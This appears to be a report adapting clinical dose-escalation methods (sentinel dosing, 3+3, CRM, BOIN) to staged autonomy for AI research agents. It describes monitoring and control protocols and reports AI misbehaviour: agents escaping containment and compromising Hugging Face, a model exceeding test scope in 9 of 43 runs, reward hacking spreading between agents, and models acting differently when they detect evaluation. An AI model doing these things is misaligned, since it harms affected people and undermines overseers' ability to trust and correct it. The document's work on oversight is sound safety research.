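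In a later trial, volunteers received the drug, renamed TAB08, at between 1/1,000 and 1/14 of the 2006 dose, or about 0.0001 to 0.007 mg/kg. This range includes both MABEL estimates. Langenhorst and colleagues report no adverse effects and no rise in inflammatory cytokines. The volunteers released more of a cytokine associated with regulatory T cells, which was the effect TeGenero had wanted. According to *In or out of control*, trials in patients with rheumatoid arthritis followed. The 2006 starting dose was above the entire range in which the drug is now known to be both active and tolerable.

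A low starting dose would not have been enough without small steps and careful observation. Four doublings from 0.007 mg/kg would have exceeded the dose that put six men in intensive care, but the staff would have had several chances to see cytokines rising before they reached that dose.

### What could serve as the dose in AI research?

A useful dose for automated AI research is one that a company can set in advance, measure, hold constant until the next decision and reverse if something goes wrong. Six candidates do very differently on these tests:

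| Candidate | Set in advance | Measured | Held constant | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of unattended work | Yes | Yes, from logs | Only for one model | Yes |
| Number of agents | Yes | Yes, counting subagents | Only for one model and setup | Yes |
| Compute | Yes | Yes, very precisely | The amount, but not its effect | Yes, for future work |
| Share of decisions made without approval | As a list, not a percentage | Roughly | Only if reviewers stay attentive | Slowly |
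| Access to the next model's training | Yes | Yes, from access logs | Yes | The access, but not its results |
| Acceleration factor | No | Months late | No | No |

Compute is the closest equivalent to a milligram, since companies already meter it and can cap it. But unlike a milligram of a drug, an hour on a chip does more as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency tripled in a year, a fixed compute budget would give a company's agents three times the effective dose, and the company would have to cut the budget by two-thirds to keep the dose constant.

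Limits on hours and numbers of agents have the same weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* predicts that self-improvement will come from compounding gains in models, tooling and orchestration, the software that coordinates agents. Any of these could raise the dose while every official limit stayed the same. Hours should also be counted from the last time a person reviewed the work. Otherwise, an agent could stop after eight hours and leave notes for a successor, obeying an eight-hour limit while the work continued unattended.

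The share of decisions made without approval comes closest to what people mean by autonomy, but the percentage alone is almost meaningless. An agent makes thousands of small choices a day, and a company could truthfully report that people approve 1% of them whether that 1% covers the largest training runs or the names of files. A list of what agents may do without approval works better. For example, it could let them launch experiments below a certain size but not change monitoring software. Even then, a reviewer who approves 200 requests a day isn't examining them closely. Reinstating approval requirements is also slow if people no longer understand the code they would have to approve.

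Access to the next model's training is easy to divide into levels, from reading the training code, to proposing changes, to making them without review. It is also the most dangerous of the six to get wrong, because it can let one dose make the next one stronger. The company can revoke the access in a minute, but if agents wrote part of the training data, the new model has already learned from it. Undoing that means going back to an earlier version of the model and losing everything since. A company should therefore raise this kind of access separately and last.

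The acceleration factor is an effect rather than a dose, like the cytokine level in a volunteer's blood, and it is known too late to guide escalation. It can still serve as an upper limit. EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) asks sponsors to set a maximum exposure in the protocol, and treats the exposure that a dose produces as more informative than the dose itself.

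The dose is therefore a written permission with several parts, not a single number. One step might allow a named model with named tools to work for eight hours between reviews, using 1% of the company's research compute. The model could launch small experiments freely and read the next model's training code, but not edit it. The permission should name the model because swapping in a stronger one changes the dose. Drug sponsors must establish the potency of what they inject for the same reason. Raising one part at a time would make it easier to tell which part caused a problem.

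### Which harms should count against an increase?

The Institute for Security and Technology reports no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause, so companies cannot simply adopt an agreed list of dose-limiting events. The FDA's test for an adverse effect in animals is a good place to start: would it be unacceptable if the first dose in a healthy volunteer caused it? By that standard, a first list for AI research would include cases where agents:

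- reach systems, accounts or data that their permission does not cover
- disable, evade or alter a monitor, or falsify logs
- change a future model's training data, rewards or tests without approval
- copy model weights or start a training run without approval
- fabricate results that people rely on, or deliberately weaken safety research
- carry on after a person has told them to stop
- damage systems or harm people outside the company.

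The escape of OpenAI's agents and their compromise of Hugging Face would have met at least two of these conditions. Blocked attempts should also be recorded, even if each counts for less than a success. The monkeys' moderate rise in cytokines was a milder form of the reaction the men had, and Attarwala's review lists it among the signs that should have prompted more caution.

Toxicologists look for open injury and for surrogate markers, such as liver enzymes in the blood, that tend to change before a patient feels ill. An AI company could similarly plant known faults in its agents' work and count how many its reviewers catch. If the catch rate falls from 90% to 60% after a dose increase, people are becoming less able to oversee the research, even if no agent has misbehaved.

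TGN1412 suggests that progress well above the pace the protocol predicted should also count as a dose-limiting event. The antibody harmed people by doing its intended task too well. Automating AI research is meant to speed it up, and enough of a speedup could outpace the people who check the results, even if every agent followed instructions and every log was accurate. Companies will like this criterion less than the others, since most of their staff would welcome the faster progress.

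### Are evaluations like animal studies?

Companies' pre-deployment tests of models may seem equivalent to the animal data, and the calculation would look the same. Suppose evaluators let agents work unattended for 80 hours in a sealed copy of the company's systems and see none of the listed events. A safety factor of 10 would then give a starting dose of eight hours in the real systems.

This is better evidence than a monkey study in that the evaluators test the same model that will do the work, so they don't need to convert between species. It is worse evidence in that a capable model, unlike a monkey, may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

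The deeper problem is that a margin protects people only if the test contains the mechanism that causes the harm, and the tests behind the factor of 160 did not. If agents become dangerous when they have real credentials, months of shared code, or a chance to shape their successor, then a short test of one agent in a clean sandbox could find no problem at any multiple of the planned dose. Immunologists got a useful answer from blood cells once they restored the crowding that the cells experience in tissue. Evaluators could similarly restore realistic conditions by using long runs, many agents and a messy codebase. They will still have to guess which conditions matter, as experts did incorrectly in 2006.

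### Starting low when the dose is already high

A MABEL start avoids some of that guesswork because it requires knowing only when the agents begin to have an effect, not how they might do harm. In AI research, the starting dose would be the smallest permission that measurably changes what the researchers produce, perhaps letting a model suggest experiments that people then choose and run. Leading companies passed that point long ago. At Anthropic, for example, Claude already writes most of the merged code.

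A company in that position could cut its agents back to the minimum and escalate again from there. This would be the cleanest design but the least likely to happen, since the company would give up most of its speed while its competitors kept theirs. It could instead declare the current level safe and apply the protocol only to increases. That would treat today's level as a NOAEL, which nobody has established. Establishing one requires a study that looks for harm and compares the result with a control group, and a company that has merely had no disaster may not have looked very hard. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI couldn't honestly claim even that.

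It would be more practical to apply the low start to each new model. The old model would keep its existing permissions, except any that had already led to a dose-limiting event, while the new one would start by proposing experiments and earn further permissions in steps. This would take time. Going from a MABEL start to the 2006 dose of TGN1412 would have taken five to seven doublings, and an AI company that took one step a month might have a newer model ready before the current one reached its full dose. It would then have to decide whether to finish the escalation or start again with the newer model, and the models that were fastest at research would always be the least tested.

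## Why test on one case first, and does that work with copies of a model?

Even a small increase in permissions can do a lot of damage if every agent in a company gets it at once. Drug trials avoid the equivalent mistake by giving each new dose to one participant, called a sentinel, before the rest of the group. Parexel's staff skipped this step in the TGN1412 trial.

### One person first

EMA issued its guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007, the year after that trial, and revised it in 2017. EMA now expects a sentinel at the start of every cohort, whether its members take the drug once or repeatedly. If the trial uses a placebo, a second sentinel can take the placebo at the same time. Staff must review all the data on the sentinels and check the stopping rules before they continue. A sponsor may skip this step but must give a scientific reason.

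The placebo helps staff judge symptoms. With only one sentinel, everyone would know that person had received the drug, and a mild headache might alarm them. With two, the staff who examine the volunteers need not know who received the drug. The volunteer on placebo also gives them a rough idea of which complaints come from needles, fasting and a night in a strange bed.

*First‐In‐Human Study to Assess the Pharmacokinetics and Safety of DS‐6016a* describes a typical arrangement. Each cohort had eight people, two of whom went first, one on the drug and one on placebo. If neither had a worrying reaction within 24 hours, the other six followed, five of them on the drug. Staff then monitored the cohort for 14 days before anyone received the next dose.

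The EMA sets no standard gap between dosing the sentinels and dosing the rest. It asks sponsors to consider how the drug moves through the body, how its effects develop and how much about it is still unknown. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* (Breithaupt-Grögler, Hardman and colleagues, 2019) reports that regulators at a 2018 forum suggested at least 24 to 48 hours, depending on the drug's half-life (the time the body takes to clear half of it).

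The gap between participants varies from trial to trial. *TRUE-1*, the protocol for a Kenyan trial of a snakebite treatment, sets it at 24 hours in one cohort and 72 hours in the next two. *Pharmacokinetics, safety, and tolerability of fosmanogepix IV to oral switch* reports a repeated-dose trial in which the first pair in a cohort took the drug or placebo for seven days before the others began. A trial can also treat a cohort in progressively larger groups. *First-in-Human Phase I Trial to Assess the Safety and Immunogenicity* describes a vaccine trial with cohorts of twelve, in which staff vaccinated one person, waited 48 hours, vaccinated two more and then four, waited another 48 hours, and vaccinated the last five.

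Not everyone at the forum thought every cohort needs a sentinel. When the organisers asked about repeated doses that people had already taken safely as single doses, 19% of respondents wanted a sentinel and 65% said it depends. When the repeated doses exceeded the single doses, 74% wanted one. Breithaupt-Grögler and colleagues report that the UK regulator accepts trials without sentinels if the sponsor justifies leaving them out, while the German regulator regularly objects when they are missing. Regulators asked the sceptics why people feel there is no risk.

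A series of safe steps is also a poor reason to stop testing on one case first. EMA notes that sentinels can become more useful late in a trial, when a small increase in dose produces a large increase in effect, or after warning signs too mild to trigger a stop.

### What one person can reveal

Suppose six people in a cohort are due to get a drug that harms a proportion p of those who take it. Dosing all six at once harms 6p people on average. If one person goes first, and the other five follow after a gap only if that person stays well, the average is p + (1 − p) × 5p, assuming the harm always appears within the gap.

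If one of six people is dosed first, and the others only if that person is unharmed, a drug that harms everyone injures one person instead of six. A drug that harms half of people injures 1.75 on average instead of 3. But if it harms one person in ten, the average only falls from 0.6 to 0.55, so testing on one person first makes almost no difference. The harm also has to be severe enough to stand out, because a slightly abnormal blood test in one person may just be chance variation.

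Sentinel dosing can also miss slow harms. In EMA's example, a serious event occurred seven days after a dose, but the protocol required only 48 hours of safety data. Harm from repeated dosing may not appear until the drug reaches steady state, when the body clears it as fast as new doses arrive.

### One project first

The clinical procedure translates fairly directly to automated research. Suppose a company has 40 projects and wants to let the agents in all of them launch training runs up to a certain size without sign-off. It would first grant the permission to one project, picked at random. A second project would serve as a control and keep the old permission. Both would get the same extra monitoring. After the gap, reviewers would compare blocked actions, altered tests and unexplained runs in the two projects. The control would give them some idea of how many problems to expect without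 the new permission.

The random choice matters because managers would otherwise tend to volunteer their tidiest and best-supervised project.

The sentinel could also be a cluster of chips or a team of agents. A cluster with its own network and credentials is the easiest to seal off, but agents inside it may lack the tools and shared code they normally use. A team is harder to contain but closer to how agents work in practice. The company can reset either kind of sentinel to its starting point and run it again, which a doctor cannot do with a trial participant.

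### Copies share their faults

Volunteers differ in their genes, age and past infections, so one person's good reaction is weak evidence about the other seven. Copies of a model have identical weights (the numbers it learns in training), so they share any fault in those weights. A sentinel run should therefore be better evidence about faults that all the agents share than one volunteer's reaction is about other people. This is an inference from how companies copy models, not an experimental result.

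Copies with identical weights can still behave differently, though. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access enabled and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a single sentinel run would have a 79% chance of missing this behaviour. If runs are independent, it takes 13 to bring that chance below 5%. Thirteen runs are much easier to arrange than a trial with thirteen patients, so a company has little excuse for relying on one.

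Repeating the same project has limited value, however. If n observations from the same setting have outcomes with a correlation of ρ, they carry as much information about the average across all settings as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent observations. With a correlation of 0.2, chosen here only for illustration, 100 runs of one project are worth about five runs on five different projects, and adding more runs would never raise that above five.

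The obvious remedy is to vary the sentinel's tasks and surroundings, and there is some evidence that this matters. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, set 100 agents to work on 71 formalised mathematical conjectures. The agents began to cheat once they reached harder open conjectures, so a sentinel that worked only on the easier ones would probably have passed. A company should therefore include the hardest work that the new permission covers in the sentinel's tasks, though one case study is not enough to show how much variety is needed.

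A missed fault also does more harm when every copy shares it. If one volunteer in a hundred has a dangerous allergy, one person falls ill, but if an unusual instruction triggers a fault in a model, a hundred copies that receive the instruction may fail together. Mixing models from several developers may help less than one would hope. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated recreation of the AISI incident in which Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. Models from other providers gave similar results, although the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

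### Agents copy one another

One volunteer's liver damage doesn't give another volunteer liver damage. Agents, by contrast, read each other's code, notes and messages, so one agent's misbehaviour can change what the others do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. (Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.)

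Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer that the test expected. How often agents did so depended heavily on what they could see:

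| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, after review by an AI that rejected nearly all cheats | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| In networks of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In networks of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

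A sentinel agent tested alone would have followed the rule 93% of the time. The company might then have extended the permission to a team, where one accepted cheat led nearly every agent that saw it to break the rule. Even when the AI reviewer caught the cheat, about a third of the agents still cheated.

Large groups also give misbehaviour more chances to start. In teams of 256 with no earlier work to copy, 2 of 159 agents cheated. If each agent independently cheated at that rate, a group of 256 would include at least one cheater about 96% of the time.

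Small differences in instructions also affected how often agents cheated. Agents in some of the smaller teams cheated 33% of the time in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. A sentinel should therefore get exactly the same instructions as the agents that will follow it.

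These rates may not carry over to a real AI company. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used only programming problems with a faulty test, and ran the first 14 experiments on one model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5's behavior may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

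Still, the swarm in Paglieri and colleagues' case study behaved much the same way without any planted cheat. According to tbreak, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one found a way to fool the grader, and the swarm then "solved" the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent ones. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing fakes, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

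It is less clear how strongly such behaviour spreads outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of AI agents in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. But the agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to persuade.

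A company could respond by making a whole team the sentinel, with its usual shared code and messages but no connection to other teams. Vaid, whose results support this, recommends that evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work. The team would need time to interact before the review. In the networks, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, so an early review would have missed most of the increase.

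The other teams should then start with fresh agents that took no part in the sentinel run. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record also seems sensible, but Vaid did not test it.

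No experiment here tested whether a team's passing result predicts how a whole company of agents will behave. Sixteen isolated agents cannot reproduce everything that happens among thousands, so connecting teams to one another should count as a separate increase in dose.

### Models may notice the test

A sentinel run is also less informative if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

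A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it normally would. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six behaved worse in the tests. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it was testing made a large one, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

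*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was being tested, which is the more worrying direction. In a deliberately tempting environment, the model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same statement barely changed its predecessor's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. Because the statement contains a hint about the test's purpose, the result is compatible with OpenAI's. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

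Companies could do more to settle this. Anthropic linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Until this is known, a failed test should count for more than a passed one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests it thought the situation was simulated. In their simulations, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

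A company can also watch the sentinel do real work, which contains no staged scenario for the model to recognise. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison supports this because it found that test results can differ substantially from behaviour in production. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of the company's internal use of its models alongside fixed tests, simulated deployment and adversarial auditing. Unusually close monitoring might alert the model that it is being tested, so later projects should get the same monitoring as the sentinel, and nobody should tell the agents which project is the sentinel or what reviewers are looking for.

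Real work has drawbacks too. A faulty test or an exposed password may not turn up during the gap, so a clean week may only mean that the agents had no opportunity to misbehave, and if they do misbehave, the damage is real. A sensible plan would be to run the staged tests first, with many repetitions and whole teams, to provoke failures that ordinary work rarely does. The first real project could then begin with restricted internet access and backups that the agents cannot change.

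## What rule should decide each increase?

After staff count the harms in one cohort, someone has to decide whether the next cohort gets a higher dose. People who decide case by case can usually find a reason to increase it, so trial protocols often include a rule for basing the decision on the count. Cancer researchers have argued for more than thirty years about which rule is best. Most still use one that would be a poor choice for AI research, but its faults show what a better rule would need.

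### The 3+3 rule

The usual rule in cancer trials is the 3+3 design. Three patients get a dose, and Bende and Németh describe what happens next:

- If none of the three has a dose-limiting event, the next three patients get the next dose up.
- If one of them does, three more patients get the same dose. The trial moves up if all three of these stay well, and otherwise moves down.
- If two or three of the first three have an event, the trial moves down.

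After moving down, staff expand the group at the lower dose to six patients. If at most one of them has an event, that dose becomes the maximum tolerated dose, which later trials normally use.

Suppose each patient has a probability p of a dose-limiting event at the current dose. The trial can move up in two ways. Either all three patients stay well, which has probability (1 − p)^3, or exactly one of them has an event, with probability 3p(1 − p)^2, and the next three all stay well. Adding the two gives

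P(move up) = (1 − p)^3 + 3p(1 − p)^2 × (1 − p)^3

A dose that seriously harms 10% of patients has about a 91% chance of passing under this rule. The chance falls to 49% for a dose that harms 30% of patients and to 17% for one that harms half.

The 3+3 rule also ignores results from other doses. Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019), in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, point out that investigators who use it never set a target for the rate of harm they would accept, so the dose they choose may have a very different rate from the one they had in mind. Suppose five doses have true event rates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 45%, and doctors want the 30% dose. The trial reaches that dose only 63% of the time, because it can stop by chance at each earlier level, and it names that dose as the maximum tolerated one only about 20% of the time.

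*Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* notes that cautious 3+3 escalation in cancer trials can leave more patients on doses too weak to help them. An AI company that stops escalating at too low a level loses research speed, which is much easier to recover from.

### Letting a model choose the next dose

In 1990, O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method (CRM), which uses the results from every dose to choose the next one. Clinicians first set a target rate of dose-limiting events, usually between 20% and 35% of patients. They then guess the event rate at each dose and fit a curve through the guesses. After each cohort, a statistician updates the curve and recommends the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target.

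Wheeler and colleagues describe a leukaemia trial of a drug called ssHHT that worked this way. It had five doses (0.5, 1, 3, 5 and 6 mg per square metre of body surface a day) and a target of 33%. From Chinese experience with a related form of the drug, the investigators guessed event rates of 5%, 10%, 15%, 33% and 50%. Their curve was

event rate = e^(3 + bx) / (1 + e^(3 + bx))

Here x is a label for the dose, and b is an unknown slope with an exponential prior distribution with a mean of 1. They chose the labels so that a slope of 1 reproduces their guesses. This makes x about −5.94 for the lowest dose, −3.71 for 5 mg and −3 for 6 mg.

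The first three patients took 0.5 mg, and none had a dose-limiting event. By Bayes' rule, each slope's new weight is proportional to its old weight, e^(−b), times the probability of seeing no events in three patients if that slope were correct, (1 − event rate at 0.5 mg)^3. Slopes near zero imply that even the lowest dose harms most people, so they lose nearly all their weight. Averaging over the remaining slopes gives an estimated event rate of about 19% at 5 mg and 28% at 6 mg. Since 28% is closer to the target, the recommended dose jumped straight from the lowest to the highest.

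The investigators refused and gave the next cohort 3 mg. One of those three patients had an event, and the model then recommended 5 mg. Four of the twelve patients who eventually took that dose had events. The trial ended after 18 patients, with 5 mg as the maximum tolerated dose and an estimated event rate of 36% at that dose.

Three people who tolerated 0.5 mg had provided almost no direct evidence about 6 mg. The recommendation came mainly from the shape of the curve and the guesses behind it. Wheeler and colleagues advise trial teams not to skip untested doses. An AI company should follow the same rule, since it would have no equivalent of the Chinese data on which to base its guesses.

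Escalation with overdose control, which Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed in 1998, deals with this problem more directly by limiting the probability that the next dose is too high. For example, a trial might use the highest dose that has less than a 25% chance of exceeding the target. After the first ssHHT cohort, the chance that the true event rate exceeded 33% was about 12% at 3 mg, just over 25% at 5 mg and 40% at 6 mg. With a 25% limit, the next dose would have been 3 mg, the dose the investigators chose by judgement.

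### A rule that fits on a card

These methods need a statistician to update a model after every cohort. *Bayesian Decision-optimal Interval Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials* (Liu and Yuan, 2013) proposed a design in which statisticians do the difficult mathematics before the trial starts. It was published in a journal in 2015 and is now called the Bayesian optimal interval design, or BOIN.

The team chooses a target rate φ, a lower rate φ₁ that would mean the dose is too weak, and a higher rate φ₂ that would mean it is too toxic. Liu and Yuan suggest 0.6 and 1.4 times the target, so a 30% target comes with 18% and 42%. The boundary for moving up is the observed event rate that 18% and 30% explain equally well:

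log((1 − φ₁)/(1 − φ)) / log(φ(1 − φ₁)/(φ₁(1 − φ)))

With these numbers, it is log(0.82/0.70) / log(0.246/0.126), or about 0.236. The boundary for moving down is the rate that 30% and 42% explain equally well:

log((1 − φ)/(1 − φ₂)) / log(φ₂(1 − φ)/(φ(1 − φ₂)))

This comes to about 0.358. If the team starts out thinking the dose is equally likely to be too low, right or too high, the number of patients cancels out of both formulas, so the same two boundaries apply throughout the trial.

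Staff then only have to count events. *Adaptive design for identifying maximum tolerated dose early to accelerate dose-finding trial* gives an example with six patients. After one event (a rate of 0.167), the next cohort gets a higher dose. After two (0.333), the dose stays the same, and after three it goes down. Under the 3+3 rule, the dose would already have gone down after two.

BOIN also has a safety rule (Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions*). Once at least three patients have taken a dose, the trial drops that dose and every higher one if there is more than a 95% probability that its event rate exceeds the target. With a 30% target, events in three of three patients or four of six trigger the rule.

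Gao, Fernandes and Klein reviewed the design for the US regulator, the FDA. They found in *Statistical Review and Evaluation* that the published formula for the upper boundary did not always minimise wrong decisions as claimed, because patients come in whole numbers. They sent the designers three rounds of comments. The designers changed the rule so that a trial moves down only when the observed rate is above the boundary, not when the two are equal. In December 2021, the FDA's *Determination Letter* declared the revised design fit for purpose.

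According to the letter, BOIN can go wrong if harm does not rise steadily with the dose, as may happen with drug combinations, or if harms appear late (a time-to-event version exists for this case). The first problem matters for AI research because a dose there combines hours, compute and access. Giving agents more hours but less access might make them safer or more dangerous, and nobody can rank such combinations in advance. A company that raises one part at a time is more likely to keep its doses in order of risk.

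### Do the newer rules work better?

Statisticians compare designs by simulating thousands of trials of invented drugs with known event rates. Gao and colleagues review a set of simulations with 1,000 random scenarios and a 25% target. BOIN, the CRM and two similar designs picked the correct dose about 15% to 20% more often than 3+3.

Individual scenarios show similar gaps. In one scenario from *The i3+3 Design for Phase I Clinical Trials* (2019), 3+3 found the maximum tolerated dose in 27% of trials, the CRM in 39% and BOIN in 44%. *Adaptive design methods in clinical trials* simulates a drug with a true maximum tolerated dose of 150 mg per square metre. The average estimate was 125 with 3+3 and 141 with the CRM, which also needed about four fewer patients.

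The newer designs are better at finding the right dose, but they are not always safer. In the simulations that Gao and colleagues review, BOIN did no better than 3+3 at keeping patients off doses with event rates of 33% or more. A Bayesian logistic regression model was the safest design overall, but it picked the correct dose 5% to 10% less often than 3+3 did. Escalation with overdose control was also safer than 3+3 and about equally accurate. A designer therefore has to choose between accuracy and caution, and for AI research should usually choose caution.

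The CRM also depends on good initial guesses. Hinsley (2019), in *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*, simulated trials with only three dose levels and at most 18 patients. The 3+3 rule found the right dose 46% of the time on average. The CRM averaged between 36% and 49%, depending on the cohort size and the initial guesses, and its success rate in individual scenarios ranged from 10% to 92%. A company is in much the same situation if it has three or four levels of autonomy and little idea of the event rate at each.

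Designs with similar averages can also differ in how often they perform badly. In Liu and Yuan's simulations, most designs had similar average performance, but BOIN was 14 to 16 percentage points less likely than the CRM to put too few patients on the right dose. Liu and Yuan give this more weight than the averages because doctors rarely run the same trial more than a few times. An AI company would escalate each model only once, so it should also prefer a rule that rarely goes badly wrong to one with a slightly better average.

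*Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* reports an "overwhelming consensus" among statisticians that 3+3 is not the best design. According to *Determining drug dose in the era of targeted therapies*, the FDA also considers model-based designs more likely to find the correct dose. Yet doctors have been slow to switch. Wheeler and colleagues cite reviews showing that 1.6% of phase I trials published between 1991 and 2006 used model-based designs, as did 5.4% of those published between 2008 and 2014. In *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, Li, Zhou and Yan (2024) found that about 10% of phase I cancer trials from 2020 to 2022 used them, while 74% still used 3+3.

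Love, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials*, surveyed researchers to find out what keeps them from using these designs. Of the 79 who answered, 57% cited a lack of training, 53% the lead investigator's preference for 3+3, and 50% a lack of resources for designing a study before it had funding. More than a fifth thought that regulators prefer 3+3, although regulators accept other designs. Clinicians also see the models as black boxes and worry that they cannot overrule them, but the ssHHT investigators overruled theirs after the first cohort.

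The doctors' preference for the 3+3 makes some sense, because everyone in the room can check its decisions and nobody can adjust a hidden assumption to get a higher dose. Almost half the escalation trials in Li and colleagues' review also never reached a maximum tolerated dose, so in many of them the choice of rule may have mattered little. An AI company would have a similar reason to want a simple rule. If only the team that wants the increase understands the statistical model used to recommend it, an outside reviewer can do little more than trust them. A rule based on careful statistics can still be simple enough to fit on a card, as BOIN is.

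Even a simple rule depends on which events people count. Wheeler and colleagues describe a trial of rViscumin, a plant protein tested against solid tumours, in which patients 11 and 26 each had a dose-limiting event. After the second event, the safety committee reclassified the first as not dose-limiting because it had cleared up the same day. The revised risk estimates were lower, and patient 27 got a higher dose than patient 26. The committee may well have been right, and only three of the 37 patients were finally counted as having a dose-limiting event. But an AI company could use the same reasoning to excuse an agent that disabled a monitor and switched it back on an hour later. The company should settle such cases in the protocol, before anyone knows which classification would allow an increase.

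### Is the highest tolerable dose the best one?

All these rules are designed to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate. This made sense for older chemotherapy, which generally killed more cancer cells at higher doses. Many newer drugs stop becoming more effective well below the maximum tolerated dose. *Recruitment, outcomes, and toxicity trends in phase I oncology trials* cites a study of almost 700 patients, most of them on targeted drugs. Patients did about equally well on less than a quarter of the maximum tolerated dose, more than three-quarters of it, or an amount in between. Patients also take targeted drugs for longer, so some harms appear only after the first treatment cycle, too late to be counted in a typical 3+3 trial.

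The FDA set up Project Optimus to change how companies choose doses of cancer drugs. Friends of Cancer Research's *Background on dose-finding in oncology* traces its public start to a 2021 interview with Richard Pazdur, who directed the FDA's cancer centre. According to Pink Sheet, a trade publication, the agency wants sponsors to do more work early on and move away from the maximum tolerated dose. FDA guidance defines an optimal dosage as one that gives the best balance of benefit and risk, or the desired effect with the least toxicity. Finding that dosage requires comparing the benefits and harms of several tolerable doses.

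An AI company should make the same comparison, because its benefits can level off too. By Amdahl's law, if agents do 80% of a project, making them 50 times faster instead of 12 times faster speeds up the whole project by only about 23%, while people have to oversee work that arrives about four times as fast. The company could randomly assign similar projects to two permission levels and compare how much checked, usable research each produces. If the results are about the same, the lower level is better, even if the higher one has caused no harm so far.

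The other dispute is about what should happen once a trial has found a dose. Traditionally, sponsors finished phase I before designing a new trial. In a seamless trial, they add larger groups of patients under the same protocol, without a pause between phases. Of the 256 cancer trials or cohorts in Li and colleagues' review, 47 went from escalation into a larger single group and 27 into a randomised phase II trial. Seamless trials save time, which matters to dying patients, and the larger groups can reveal harms too rare to show up in a cohort of three.

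The danger is that hundreds of people may take a dose that only six have tried. If none of n people is seriously harmed, the highest rate of serious harm compatible with that result at 95% confidence is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For n = 6, this is 39%. If a sponsor then enrolled 200 people at once, a rate that high would mean serious harm to about 79 of them on average.

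AI companies can expand even faster, because they don't have to recruit participants. They can extend a permission that worked for six projects to every agent in the company the same afternoon. The protocol should count wider use of a permission as an increase, even if the permission doesn't change, and require a review at set sizes, such as 6, 60 and 600 projects.

### Applying the rules to AI agents

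The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests provide a real case for trying the 3+3 rule. According to Anthropic's assessment, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%.

If reviewers counted each such run as a dose-limiting event, the 3+3 formula with p = 0.21 would give a 69% chance of moving up. A rule that looks at no more than six runs would therefore usually give more autonomy to a model that oversteps in about one run in five. A model that overstepped in only 3% of runs would pass 99% of the time, but it would still overstep in about 30 of 1,000 similar runs.

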